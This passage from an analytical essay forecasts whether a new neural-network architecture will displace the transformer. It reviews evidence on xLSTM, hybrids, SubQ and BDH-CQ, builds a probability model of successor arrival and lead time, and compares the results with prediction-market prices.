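The largest of these concerns xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Over almost five orders of magnitude of computation, xLSTMs had lower prediction error than transformers trained with the same amount. Beck and colleagues' rough explanation is that recurrence takes less computation than attention, so the same amount can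 train a larger network. The xLSTM's advantage grew with longer texts. As the training texts grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best transformer size for a given amount of computation shrank, while the best xLSTM size hardly changed.

However, Beck and colleagues develop xLSTM themselves, and they compared it with the design of Llama 2, a 2023 transformer with full attention in every layer. A transformer with the kinds of attention common in 2026, which need less compute, would be a stronger baseline. Prediction error is also an average over all tokens, and few tokens depend on exact recall of something far back in the text.

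*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested recall separately by training small models to read a list of stored bits and report one of them. The transformer stayed nearly perfect. A purely recurrent network of Gated DeltaNet layers was right 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% with 128, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. When the models instead had to follow a series of updates and report the final state, the recurrent network stayed nearly perfect, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the series grew longer.

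Recurrent networks now match transformers on prediction error at small scale and do better on some tasks, but they still do worse on recall. None has a confirmed advantage at the size of a leading model.

### Hybrids

Hybrids keep enough attention to avoid the recall problem, and the evidence for them is better. At the Allen Institute for AI, Merrill and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter hybrid on up to six trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, the institute's transformer of the same size. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this run took about three quarters as much computation as all 672 runs in the xLSTM study combined. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, and its prediction error on web text with 35% fewer.

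The hybrid's other results were mostly better too. On RULER, which tests how well a model finds items in long inputs, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3, when Merrill and colleagues extended both models to long texts in the same way. A different extension method raised the hybrid's score to 85.0. But Olmo 3, the transformer, scored higher at 4,000 tokens, 95.8 to 92.8, and was also better at code and general questions before the later stages of training.

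Olmo 3 already saves compute by having three quarters of its layers attend only to a window of nearby tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers with recurrent ones. Their experiment shows that recurrent layers work better alongside full attention than windowed layers do, but not that a hybrid beats a transformer with full attention in every layer.

Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models, of up to about a billion parameters, and projected the results to larger sizes. A transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at one billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. The purely recurrent network needed more tokens than the transformer at one billion parameters, but at 70 billion the transformer would need about 1.7 times as many. If the projection holds, a design that looks poor in small tests could become competitive in large ones. However, 70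 billion parameters is about 70 times the size of the largest model in the series. The projection also covers only prediction error, so it doesn't show whether the recall problem would go away.

Developers have adopted hybrids without waiting for confirmation at full size. Qwen3.5, Moonshot's Kimi Linear, IBM's Granite 4.0 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H are all hybrids. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another from November, with three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each layer of full attention. In tests with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, its developers found that Kimi Delta Attention had slightly lower prediction error than Gated DeltaNet and scored 2 to 6 points higher in mathematics. The recurrent layers in hybrids are evidently still improving.

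Companies may have adopted hybrids largely to save memory. Merrill and colleagues calculate that a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 mebibyte while generating text, compared with 128 mebibytes for a memory-saving kind of attention layer with 32,000 tokens of text. A company could want that saving even if the hybrid performed no better than a transformer. Leading models now use hybrid designs, at least among those with published designs, but nobody has published a full-size comparison with a transformer trained on the same data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish enough detail to show whether their models are also hybrids.

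### Diffusion, world models and BDH-CQ

Text diffusion models are usually transformers trained by a new method. LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion model from 2025, lacks the mask that keeps a token from drawing on later ones, but the rest of the transformer design is largely unchanged.

Much of the work on world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings change, also concerns training more than architecture. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, bases his version on JEPA, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. The Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains that a JEPA model predicts a compressed summary of what comes next and ignores details such as individual pixels. On command, a robot running V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen. Despite its name, JEPA is mainly a training scheme, and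 V-JEPA 2 uses vision transformers. JEPA's success would be a change of paradigm, but the successful model might well still be a transformer.

BDH-CQ, from the company Pathway, is closer to a new architecture. It reasons by repeatedly processing an internal set of numbers instead of writing out its reasoning as text, so it can think for longer without using more memory. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that it solved almost 30% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of inferring a rule from a few examples, with only 150 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scored slightly higher at about 11 times the cost. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the transformer paper, and Richard Zhong of New York University each reproduced BDH-CQ's result.

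Their replications make the score credible but don't establish parity. Many models score far higher on the same puzzles, and BDH-CQ is not yet a language model. A low cost per puzzle is also easier for a small specialized system to achieve than for a general model that can also write software. The most informative comparison would be with a transformer of the same size, trained on the same puzzles and allowed the same number of loops. So far BDH-CQ is a published idea with one interesting result. Pathway plans to scale the design to 600 billion parameters, 4,000 times its present size, and to build a language model from it.

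### The SubQ case

The most publicized challenger of 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a candidate has appeared. On 5 May, Subquadratic, a start-up in Miami, announced SubQ. In *Introducing SubQ*, co-founder Justin Dangel (2026) described the work as a ground-up redesign of attention. He called SubQ the first language model on a "fully subquadratic" architecture, meaning that its computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length. He claimed that it grows only in proportion to length, and that at 12 million tokens SubQ's attention needed almost 1,000 times less computation than that of other leading models. A preview version scored 95.6% on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 94.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 81.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, against 80.8% for Opus.

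Researchers objected within hours, VentureBeat reported in *Miami startup Subquadratic claims 1,000x AI efficiency gain with SubQ model*. Will Depue, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that SubQ was "almost surely a sparse attention finetune of Kimi or DeepSeek", two families of open Chinese models. Alex Whedon, then Subquadratic's chief technology officer, confirmed that the company had started from the weights of open-source models, citing its funding and maturity. Depue also thought the reported speeds were inconsistent with the claims about linear growth.

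The scores also had problems. The company had published only three benchmarks, all in areas SubQ was built for, and had run each model once. On MRCR v2, which requires finding several pieces of information in a long text, a research version scored 83, but the version offered to customers scored 65.9, below the 74 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company said that a RULER test costing about $2,600 on Claude Opus cost $8 on SubQ, but it had published no prices to check this against.

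Observers also remembered Magic.dev, which in August 2024 announced a model that could read 100 million tokens, also with a thousandfold gain in efficiency, and raised about $500 million. By early 2026 there was no public evidence that anybody outside the company was using the model.

On 16 June Subquadratic released details of a second version. *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) says that the team took an existing open-weight model, replaced its dense attention and continued training on roughly a trillion tokens of long documents. An outside evaluation, which Subquadratic had commissioned from the AI testing company Appen, came out the same day. In *Technical Benchmark Brief*, Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026) report that SubQ found a single hidden fact in all 50 trials at one million tokens, all 50 at two million, and 98% of trials at 6 and 12 million. It also solved 89.7% of 1,055 programming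 problems from LiveCodeBench in at least one of four attempts.

Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* says that Appen tested nothing beyond two million tokens. That contradicts Appen's own account. The confusion may have arisen because Appen ran the longest tests on a smaller "nano" variant, whereas Subquadratic lists the 12-million-token result under SubQ 1.1 Small. Finding one fact is also the easiest kind of long-text task, so a model could do it and still fail to connect facts from different chapters.

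Appen had no access to the model's weights or training data. But Clubic reports that Appen obtained the attention code for the speed test and ran it side by side with FlashAttention-2, a standard fast implementation of full attention. SubQ's code was 56 times as fast at one million tokens.

The speed figures fit linear growth reasonably well. If the computation for full attention grows with the square of the text's length and SubQ's grows in proportion to length, SubQ's advantage should also grow in proportion to length. In May the company claimed a 7.2-fold speedup at 128,000 tokens and a 52.2-fold speedup at one million, so the advantage was 7.3 times as large for a text 7.8 times as long. But the "nearly 1,000" figure looks high. Subquadratic reports a 64.5-fold saving in computation at one million tokens, which would become 774-fold at 12 million if it grew in proportion to length. It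 also says that SubQ computes only 0.13% of the possible relationships at 12 million tokens, a 769-fold saving.

The speed test and the benchmarks don't show how the new attention affects a model's general ability. Much of SubQ's knowledge comes from the open model it was built on, and its programming score may come more from that model than from anything Subquadratic added. A fair test would give the same open model the same extra training with its original attention and compare the result with SubQ. Depue told The Next Web, in *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI*, that the company may have built something real and useful but that public evidence did not yet support the stronger claim.

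Subquadratic put its next model, Savant, on general release on 2 December. Savant accepts four million tokens, though in May the company had aimed for 50 million by the end of the year. Whedon, by now the chief executive, said he wanted customers to get used to four million first (Dotson, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, 2026). *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (Subquadratic, 2026) reports the company's own tests, in which Savant scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 on reasoning across several documents (84.5 to 82.2), lower on software engineering (66.4 to 71.0) and much lower on financial work (52.2 to 64.8). These scores are respectable for a small company but do not show an advantage over leading models.

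Even if every claim about SubQ were true, it would be a doubtful candidate to replace the transformer. It still computes attention and only uses less computation to choose which pairs of tokens to compare. By the 2017 description, that makes it a transformer with a new component. Subquadratic easily fitted it into someone else's model, which also suggests that it is a component rather than a new architecture.

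### Challengers that did not take over

SubQ is one of many proposed replacements for full attention. Researchers have offered them almost every year since the transformer became dominant, and many looked good at the time. *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2020), for example, promised a close approximation of ordinary attention at linear cost, with mathematical guarantees and competitive results on tasks from images to proteins. Six years later, *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) lists it among earlier work on the same problem.

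| Challenger | Year | Why it looked promising | By the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformer, Linformer, Performer | 2020 | Much cheaper attention on long texts | No leading language model known to use them |
| Linear attention | 2020 | Constant memory while writing | Survives in hybrids |
| S4 | 2021 | Strong results on very long sequences | Led to Mamba |
| RWKV | 2023 | Recurrent, but trains in parallel | No leading model |
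| Mamba | 2023 | Matched larger transformers at small scale | Survives in hybrids |
| xLSTM | 2024 | Lower prediction error up to 7 billion parameters | No leading model |
| Magic.dev's LTM-2-mini | 2024 | Claimed to read 100 million tokens | No public use |
| MiniMax-01 | 2025 | Linear attention in a large model | Developer's later model M2 returned to full attention |

None of the eight rows describes a design that replaced the transformer. That is evidence that any one candidate will probably fail, but it doesn't give the false-alarm rate, $f$. Since $f$ depends on whether at least one candidate is visible at a given moment, it should be estimated by counting moments of observation rather than candidates.

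If hybrids don't count as replacements, the transformer kept its place for at least two years after the end of each year from 2019 to 2024, so any candidate visible on those six dates was a false alarm. A published alternative to attention existed on five of the dates, from 2020 on. Mamba had clearly shown small-scale parity by the end of 2023 and still had at the end of 2024, and a generous reading of the Performer results would add 2020, 2021 and 2022. No candidate had outside confirmation in large models on any of the six dates. Laplace's rule of succession gives rough estimates from these counts.

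| Standard for a candidate | Occasions with one visible | Estimated $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 5 of 6 | 0.75 |
| Small-scale parity | 2 to 5 of 6 | 0.38 to 0.75 |
| Outside confirmation | 0 of 6 | 0.13 |
| Leading use | 0 of 6 | 0.13 |

The six occasions overlap and share many of the same rivals, so they contain less information than six independent cases would. They probably also understate today's $f$ for the two easier standards, because results stay published. Unless researchers lose interest in Mamba or xLSTM, some rival with small-scale parity will be visible in every future year, whether or not a new architecture is coming.

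The remaining question is how much it should matter that such rivals are visible now. Seeing a candidate multiplies the odds of a replacement by $d/f$. Using the earlier relation $d=v+(1-v)f$, that is

$$\frac{d}{f}=1-v+\frac{v}{f}$$

where $v$ is the chance that the true successor itself is visible. For a two-year horizon the middle estimate of $v$ was 0.8. With $f$ between 0.38 and 0.75, seeing a rival with small-scale parity would multiply the odds by between 1.3 and 2.3. Mamba deserves less than that. It has been visible for three years, and none of the five past successors in machine learning needed more than two years from its first strong result to dominance. A rival that appeared last month would be more of a reason to revise the forecast than one that has been waiting since 2023.

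### Replacement by degrees

Many of these challengers failed as replacements, but other models now use parts of them. Linear attention and state-space layers do most of the mixing between tokens in hybrids, and sparse attention has also been adopted as a component. According to Verdict, DeepSeek introduced its own version in late 2025, in which a small indexer scores the earlier tokens and full attention then runs only on the highest-scoring ones. This cut the cost of processing long texts enough for DeepSeek to roughly halve its prices, and similar designs are spreading through other Chinese open models. Whedon argues that DeepSeek's indexer still has to look at every earlier token, so total computation still grows with the square of the text's length. Verdict expects mainstream models to absorb such techniques, and considers this more likely than a completely new design.

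Companies have a practical reason to add new ideas to the transformer rather than replace it. They can adopt a better layer and keep their data, their training code and sometimes even the weights of their old model, as Subquadratic did, but they would have to start again with a wholly different network. A rival architecture therefore has to beat a transformer that already includes the rival's best idea, which is much harder than beating the current transformer.

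The borrowed parts do more than improve efficiency, though. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examines how hybrids retrieve information and finds that the linear layers build the query, which the softmax layers then use to look up the answer. The linear layers therefore take part in retrieval, the task for which developers kept attention. If this is typical, the remaining attention layers would be difficult to remove, because the rest of the network has learned to rely on them for lookups.

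This means the transformer could be replaced gradually, with no single date on which it happens. Every mixing layer in the 2017 transformer used full attention, but only a quarter do in Qwen3.5. If later models keep it in one layer in eight, then one in sixteen, and finally none, the dominant design will have changed completely, although each step was a modest improvement on a model that people still called a transformer. The share of layers with full attention could also rise again, as it did at MiniMax. A forecaster who wants a question with a clear answer could ask whether most leading open models in 2030 will have full attention in fewer than a tenth of their layers.

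### What the money shows

Investors are funding alternatives. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, is working on world models, which predict the results of actions. The publication Transformer reports that most of the other companies looking beyond language models have chosen world models or reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, and that at least one will not say what it is doing. Pathway is developing BDH. Flourish, led by Thomas Reardon, is trying other ways to make AI more efficient. Subquadratic raised $29 million in its first funding round, at a reported valuation of $500 million.

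These sums are weak evidence about whether a successor is near, because investing in a company can make sense even if it will probably fail. If a successor to the transformer would make its owner worth $100 billion, an investment at a $500 million valuation breaks even at a 0.5% chance of success, ignoring the cost of waiting and of later funding rounds. Someone who is 99% sure that SubQ will not replace the transformer could still reasonably buy shares.

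Funding also depends on conditions unrelated to a design's merits. When AI companies are highly valued, investors will finance well-known researchers who leave them, whether or not a successor to the transformer exists. Magic.dev raised more than fifteen times as much as Subquadratic, with no visible result. In chip making, IBM spent a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, which never became the dominant technology. Most of the money Transformer describes is going into new ways of learning, which might use transformers throughout.

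Funding the search for new architectures should raise the rate at which candidates appear. It could matter most for designs that need years of work before they show any advantage, because companies with a product to improve give those designs little attention. That is a reason to expect somewhat more candidates later, but the funding itself shouldn't count as a visible candidate now.

### Where the premise holds

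The table compares each approach with the four standards. The last column matters as much as the others because several of the most successful approaches would not replace the current architecture even if they were widely adopted.

| Approach | Published | Small-scale parity | Outside confirmation in large models | Use in leading models | Would it replace the transformer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
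| Mamba, RWKV, xLSTM | Yes | On prediction error, not recall | No | No | Yes |
| Hybrids | Yes | Yes | Not yet, best test at 7 billion | Yes, among open models | Partly |
| Sparse attention, including SubQ | Yes | Yes | For speed and retrieval only | Yes, at DeepSeek | No |
| Text diffusion | Yes | Roughly | No | No | Usually not |
| JEPA world models | Yes | Not tested on language | No | No | Not necessarily |
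| BDH-CQ | Yes | One puzzle test | No | No | Yes |

For networks with no attention, or almost none, the claim that no candidate is visible is true only if a candidate must have an independently confirmed advantage in large models or be used in leading ones. It is false if a published idea or small-scale parity on prediction error is enough. If hybrids count as replacements, the claim is also false by the standard of leading use, because Qwen3.5 is a leading model with a hybrid architecture.

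People who say that no candidate is visible usually mean that none meets the demanding standard, and they are right. But the transformer met that standard only about a year before it became dominant, so anyone who relies on the standard should assume a lead time of about one year, rather than the two years that past successors took from their first strong result.

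## Combining the evidence into a probability

A likelihood ratio applies to only one horizon, so a forecaster who uses ratios needs a separate detection rate for each horizon. It is easier to model how successors appear and take over, and use one formula for every horizon.

### An estimate for every horizon

The model has two inputs, the arrival rate, $\lambda$, and the lead time, $L$. The arrival rate is the expected number of successors that become visible per year, counting only designs that go on to win.

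If no successor is visible today, one has to appear and then spend $L$ years winning over the field. To win within $h$ years, it must appear during the first $h-L$ of them. If successors appear at random but at a steady average rate, the chance that none appears in that time is $e^{-\lambda(h-L)}$. The chance of a replacement is therefore

$$P(h)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } h\le L\\[2pt] 1-e^{-\lambda(h-L)} & \text{if } h>L\end{cases}$$

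This estimate uses $\lambda=0.1$, or one successor per decade, and a lead time of $L=3$ years. The rate fits the record reasonably well, since vision and language together had three changes of main architecture in 28 field-years. The lead time is a year longer than past successors usually needed after their first strong result, which allows for some of the slow planning that Rush expects.

A forecaster who knew the arrival rate $\lambda$ but had not checked the field for candidates would have to allow for a successor that was already partway to taking over. A takeover could then happen at any time, so the chance of at least one within the horizon $h$ would be $1-e^{-\lambda h}$.

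| Horizon | No successor visible | Absence ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0% | 26% |
| 5 years | 18% | 39% |
| 10 years | 50% | 63% |

Looking at the field and finding nothing removes only the takeovers that would have happened in the next three years.

The five-year result agrees with the likelihood-ratio method. In this model, any successor visible today wins within three years. So if no replacement happens within five years, none can be visible now, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is zero. The detection rate is the chance that a successor is visible now, divided by the chance of a replacement within five years:

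$$d=\frac{1-e^{-0.3}}{1-e^{-0.5}}=\frac{0.259}{0.393}=0.66$$

The prior odds are 0.393 to 0.607, or 0.65. Multiplying them by $1-d=0.34$ gives odds of 0.22, which is a probability of 18%. The rougher formula $L/h$ would give a detection rate of 0.60 instead of 0.66, because at a steady rate the first takeover is somewhat more likely to come early in the five years than late.

### Successors that nobody has noticed

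A forecast of zero for the next three years is too confident. Applied at the end of 2016, six months before the transformer was published, the same formula would have given no chance of a new dominant architecture by the end of 2019, but the transformer was dominant by then.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an unseen successor already exists and will win within three years. The field keeps its present architecture only if there is no such design and no new arrival wins in time, so

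$$P(h)=1-0.95\,e^{-\lambda(h-L)}\qquad\text{for } h\ge L$$

The three figures become 5%, 22% and 53%. The correction is all of the three-year forecast but hardly changes the ten-year one.

The 5% isn't arbitrary. The earlier guess that observers recognize 80% of successors leaves 20% that they miss. At one successor per decade, missed successors arrive at 0.02 a year. The chance that at least one arrived in the past three years and is now on its way is $1-e^{-0.06}$, or 5.8%. More generally, if observers recognize a share $r$ of successors, the formula for horizons longer than the lead time is

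$$P(h)=1-e^{-\lambda(h-rL)}$$

Missing a fifth of all successors therefore has the same effect as shortening the warning from 3 years to 2.4. Secrecy mainly affects the near-term estimate. If observers missed half of all successors because most good work had become secret, the chance of a replacement within three years would rise to 14%, while the ten-year chance would rise only to 57%.

### Rivals that are visible but unproven

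Mamba, xLSTM and BDH-CQ each have some chance, $p_i$, of replacing the transformer within the horizon. If these chances are independent, each rival adds one factor to the formula:

$$P(h)=1-0.95\,e^{-\lambda(h-L)}\prod_i(1-p_i)$$

None of the eight past challengers listed has replaced the transformer, so Laplace's rule gives the next comparable design about a 10% chance. Mamba's chance is lower because it has already gone three years without succeeding. If half of all winning designs would have taken over in that time, its chance falls to about 5%, with perhaps 3 percentage points of that in the next five years. Giving recurrent networks 3% as a group and BDH-CQ 1% raises the five-year forecast from 22% to 25%. The rivals' chances are probably not independent, because all of them improve if transformers stall, but they are so small that assuming independence changes the forecast by at most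 a few points.

The lead time $L$ has to match the standard for a candidate. If a design counts only once outsiders have confirmed its advantage in large models, $L$ is 1 and the five-year forecast is 33%, leaving out unseen successors. Adding Mamba separately would then count it twice, because the arrival rate already includes any design that meets the standard later. If small-scale parity is enough, $L$ is 3, rivals such as Mamba need their own factors, and the forecast is 21%.

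The 21% estimate is better because it uses more information. At one successor per decade, there is normally an 18% chance that a future successor has passed the small tests but not yet the large ones. A forecaster who has examined the designs now at that stage, and puts the chance that one of them will succeed at 4%, has learned that a successor is less likely than usual in the next few years.

Counting hybrids as a new architecture can change the total much more than any plausible adjustment to the estimate for unseen successors. IBM's *Hybrid thinking* describes Granite 4.0 as mostly state-space layers with an occasional transformer layer, and Kate Soule, who directs technical product management for the models, calls this "a whole new type of architecture". If a forecaster agrees with her and gives hybrids an even chance of becoming the standard design within five years, the total rises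 from 25% to 63%. What follows excludes hybrids unless a published question includes them.

### Lead times that vary

With a fixed lead time of three years, Mamba would by now have either won or failed. Real lead times vary, and the formula can allow for that by replacing $h-L$ with its average over the possible lead times, counting it as zero whenever the lead time is longer than the horizon:

$$P(h)=1-e^{-\lambda\,E[\max(0,\,h-L)]}$$

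Suppose a successor is equally likely to need one, three or five years to win after it appears. Over a three-year horizon, only a successor that needs one year can win in time, and it must appear within the first two years. Averaged over the three cases, the window for appearing is two thirds of a year, which raises the chance of a replacement from zero to 6%. The five-year and ten-year forecasts stay at 18% and 50%, because every lead time fits within those horizons and only the average lead time matters.

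A wider spread in lead times can change the five-year chance, even if the average stays the same. The record is consistent with half of all successors needing two years and half needing ten, which averages six years. A fixed lead time of six years would rule out a replacement within five. With the mixture, the five-year chance is 14%, all of it from fast successors. The ten-year chance is 33% in both cases.

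Anyone who believes that a new architecture takes ten years to go from publication to dominance should also be slower to claim that no successor is visible. For most of that decade, a successor would look like Mamba does now, public for years and useful in some places but not yet dominant.

### Which input matters most

The record supports a range for each input. An arrival rate of 0.05 per year gives a 22% chance of a change within five years, before accounting for the absence of visible candidates, and a rate of 0.1 gives 39%. These figures are close to the ends of the 20% to 40% range that best fits the years since 2017, so the central case here already uses a fairly high rate. A rate of 0.2 is less plausible because it would give only a one-in-six chance of nine years without another successor, but automated search could conceivably double the present rate. The lead time ranges from one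 year, for a design that spreads almost as soon as outsiders see it, to four years, for slow adoption.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves out both unseen successors and visible rivals.

| Arrival rate | Lead time | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 years | 0% | 18% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 3 years | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 3 years | 0% | 33% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 1 year | 18% | 33% | 59% |
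| 0.1 | 2 years | 10% | 26% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 4 years | 0% | 10% | 45% |

The three-year forecast depends almost entirely on the lead time and the chance of an unseen successor. Doubling the rate at which new architectures arrive has no effect if none of them can win in time. At five years, the arrival rate and the lead time matter equally, and varying either one moves the forecast between 10% and 33%. At ten years, the arrival rate matters about three times as much as the lead time.

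This is because both inputs act through the product $\lambda(h-L)$. With a three-year lead time, a successor must appear within two years to win within five, so one more year of lead time halves the window. To win within ten years, it has seven years to appear, and the extra year shortens that window by a seventh. Changing both inputs together widens the five-year range to between 5% and 55%, which shows how little four or five historical cases can settle.

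Uncertainty about the rate also changes the ten-year figure in a predictable direction. The formula behind Lindy's law allows for it. With a three-year lead, it gives

$$P(h)=1-\frac{9}{9+(h-3)}$$

which is 18% at five years, as before, but 44% at ten instead of 50%. Some of the possible rates are very low, and a forecaster who takes them seriously can't become confident of a change simply by waiting longer. With the 5% for an unseen successor, the forecasts are 5%, 22% and 47%. The 47% is a better ten-year estimate than 53%, since nobody knows the rate.

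### Counting the same years twice

The lack of a successor to the transformer since 2017 can lower the forecast twice, once by reducing the estimated arrival rate and again through the absence of a visible candidate. A forecaster who treats these as separate evidence will get too low a probability.

With a lead time of three years, a successor that became visible in 2024 would not yet have replaced the transformer by the end of 2026. The transformer's survival until then therefore shows only that no successor became visible in the six years from 2017 to 2023. For the three years since, the evidence is that no successor is visible today.

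Based on the six years alone, the same averaging formula gives a 45% chance of a takeover within five years ($1-6/11$). Adding the observation that no candidate is visible lowers the chance to 18%, a likelihood ratio of 0.27. This ratio is below the earlier 0.34 because three more years without a successor also lower the estimated arrival rate.

Suppose the forecaster starts from Lindy's law in its usual form, which counts all nine years and gives 36%. That figure already reflects the absence of a new successor between 2023 and 2026, so multiplying its odds by 0.27, which gives 13%, counts those three years twice. To avoid this, the forecaster can count the nine years once and treat the 36% as the chance that a new successor will appear within five years. A successor would need three years to win, so to win within five it would have to appear within the first two. The chance of that is again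 18%.

Using other people's forecasts can also lead to double counting. Traders on a prediction market know that nobody has found a convincing replacement, and their price presumably reflects this. Multiplying the market's odds by a likelihood ratio for the absence of candidates would count that knowledge twice. A forecaster would also double count by lowering the arrival rate because a long search has failed and then treating the failed search as a separate argument.

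### Prices on Metaculus and Manifold

Two forecasting sites host questions almost identical to Rush and Frankle's bet on whether transformers will lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, and their forecasts differ widely. On Metaculus, 19 forecasters put the chance at 98% in October 2025. On Manifold, where 129 people had traded, the market's probability was 64% in April 2026.

Both forecasts have risen as the deadline has approached. The Metaculus forecast was 72% in October 2024, with 13 forecasters, and the Manifold forecast was 56% in August 2025, with 126 traders. The table shows the chances that transformers lose the lead implied by these forecasts, alongside those from this section's model, assuming that no successor was visible on any of the dates and that only an unnoticed one could take the lead in time. The last column ignores the absence of candidates.

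| Forecast | Years left | People | Chance that transformers lose the lead | Model | Model ignoring absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2024 | 2.25 | 13 | 28% | 4% | 20% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 1.25 | 19 | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Manifold, August 2025 | 1.4 | 126 | 44% | 3% | 13% |
| Manifold, April 2026 | 0.75 | 129 | 36% | 1% | 7% |

The comparison is loose because a design could top the benchmarks before most developers adopt it. Still, the Metaculus forecast moved as one would expect if forecasters slowly took the absence of visible candidates into account. In 2024 it was closer to the column that leaves out this evidence, and a year later it matched the model.

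Manifold's price is much harder to justify. A 36% chance of losing the lead in nine months implies about 0.6 changes a year that come with no warning, six times the rate in the central case. The difference in wording doesn't justify the price either, because Manifold's version is easier for transformers to satisfy, so its price should be the higher of the two.

Doubt about how the question will resolve, especially if a hybrid leads, explains part of the gap. But to get to 36% from that doubt alone, a trader would need to think, for instance, that a hybrid has a 60% chance of leading and that the judge has a 60% chance of ruling that hybrids don't count. Both numbers look too high, given how leniently Rush treated mixtures of experts.

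The more likely explanation is that few people have a reason to correct the price. Somebody who bought at 64% in April and was right would make a profit of 56% in nine months. Professional traders would pursue that profit in a real-money market, but Manifold uses play money, and traders can often use it on questions that resolve sooner. One trader who had bet against transformers left the market, arguing that research was turning from architecture search to new methods of reinforcement learning. This is a reasonable argument about the arrival rate, but one trader's exit has a limited effect on the price.

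Metaculus is the better guide for this date, although its forecast is older and comes from only 19 people. An earlier Metaculus question, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), helps in interpreting the last few percent. It asked about December 2025. The forecast was 87% in January 2025, with 62 forecasters. It rose to 90% by August, with 65, and to 94% shortly before the question closed, with 66. A 6% chance of a new architecture taking the lead at the last moment is not believable when nobody could name one. Most of that 6% must have come from doubt about the wording or from old forecasts that people never updated. The same causes may account for some of the 2% on the 2027 question.

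The outcome of the 2027 questions will be nearly useless as a test of the argument from absence. In April 2026, the model gave transformers a 99% chance of keeping the lead, and the version that ignores absence gave them 93%. A win for Frankle would therefore favor the model over that version by a factor of only 1.06.

A forecast with a later deadline would be more useful, but the available ones attract very little trading. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stands at 15%. For a yes, transformers would have to lose their position in most of four fields (language, vision, multimodal learning and time series), and hybrids that contain transformer parts don't count as a loss. That should be less likely than a change in language alone, for which the model gives 4% even with two full years to go. But only six people have traded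 on the question, for a total of 155 units of play money, so one person could have set the price.

Other Manifold questions show how much the definition matters, though their prices deserve little weight. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* is about whether a single model, chosen by the question's author, will be transformer-like. In September 2025, ten traders put that at 63%, which leaves 37% for something else. The question has a detailed list of permitted modifications, so a model could fail to count as transformer-like without being a clean break from the transformer. The criteria for Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* are looser still. Text diffusion or a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components would count, provided the model is also clearly better than earlier ones in some important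 way. Three traders put it at 46%.

Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* separates the sizes of change better than the others. Nine traders give 7% to transformers reaching AGI essentially as they are, 50% to breakthroughs that build on transformers, 38% to a paradigm shift such as JEPA, and 5% to a large model of the present kind with a different architecture, such as Mamba. If the traders are right, anything new before AGI probably won't be a replacement of this last kind, which is the kind the argument from absence is about. The categories overlap, though, since a JEPA model can be built from transformers.

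### Predictions from people who build the models

In April 2025, Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the transformer paper and now runs the AI company Cohere, described on the podcast Unsupervised Learning how wrong he had been about how long transformers would last. According to TubeGraph's time-stamped summary of the episode, *CEO of Cohere Aidan Gomez on Scaling Limits Emerging* (2025), he said that in 2018 he would have put the chance of still using transformers seven years later "pretty close to zero".

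If that means about 5%, Gomez was assuming roughly 0.43 changes a year. The field had just had two changes in five years, or 0.4 a year, so his expectation was reasonable given the recent past. He could not know that the pace was about to drop. His recollection is a reason not to estimate the rate from a short run of busy years, or to assume that a quiet run will last.

He also wrongly expected state-space models to replace transformers, and even named a meeting room after them. Developers then found that they could put the useful parts of a state-space model into a transformer, which removed the reason for a full switch. In the same interview he expressed a hope, not a forecast, that new architectures would appear within the next five to ten years. The model's probabilities of 22% and 47% mean that this could easily not happen.

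Sam Altman made his bet on another architecture in a February 2026 talk at TreeHacks, a student hackathon at Stanford. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he told second-year students they would graduate into a world with AGI. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes the bet and Altman's advice to use AI to look for such a breakthrough.

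In the quoted remark, Altman says that a better architecture exists, but not that AGI depends on finding it. Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, goes further and treats the remark as an admission that scaling alone will not produce AGI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* quotes Altman saying later, also at Stanford, that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided", which is compatible with his earlier remark.

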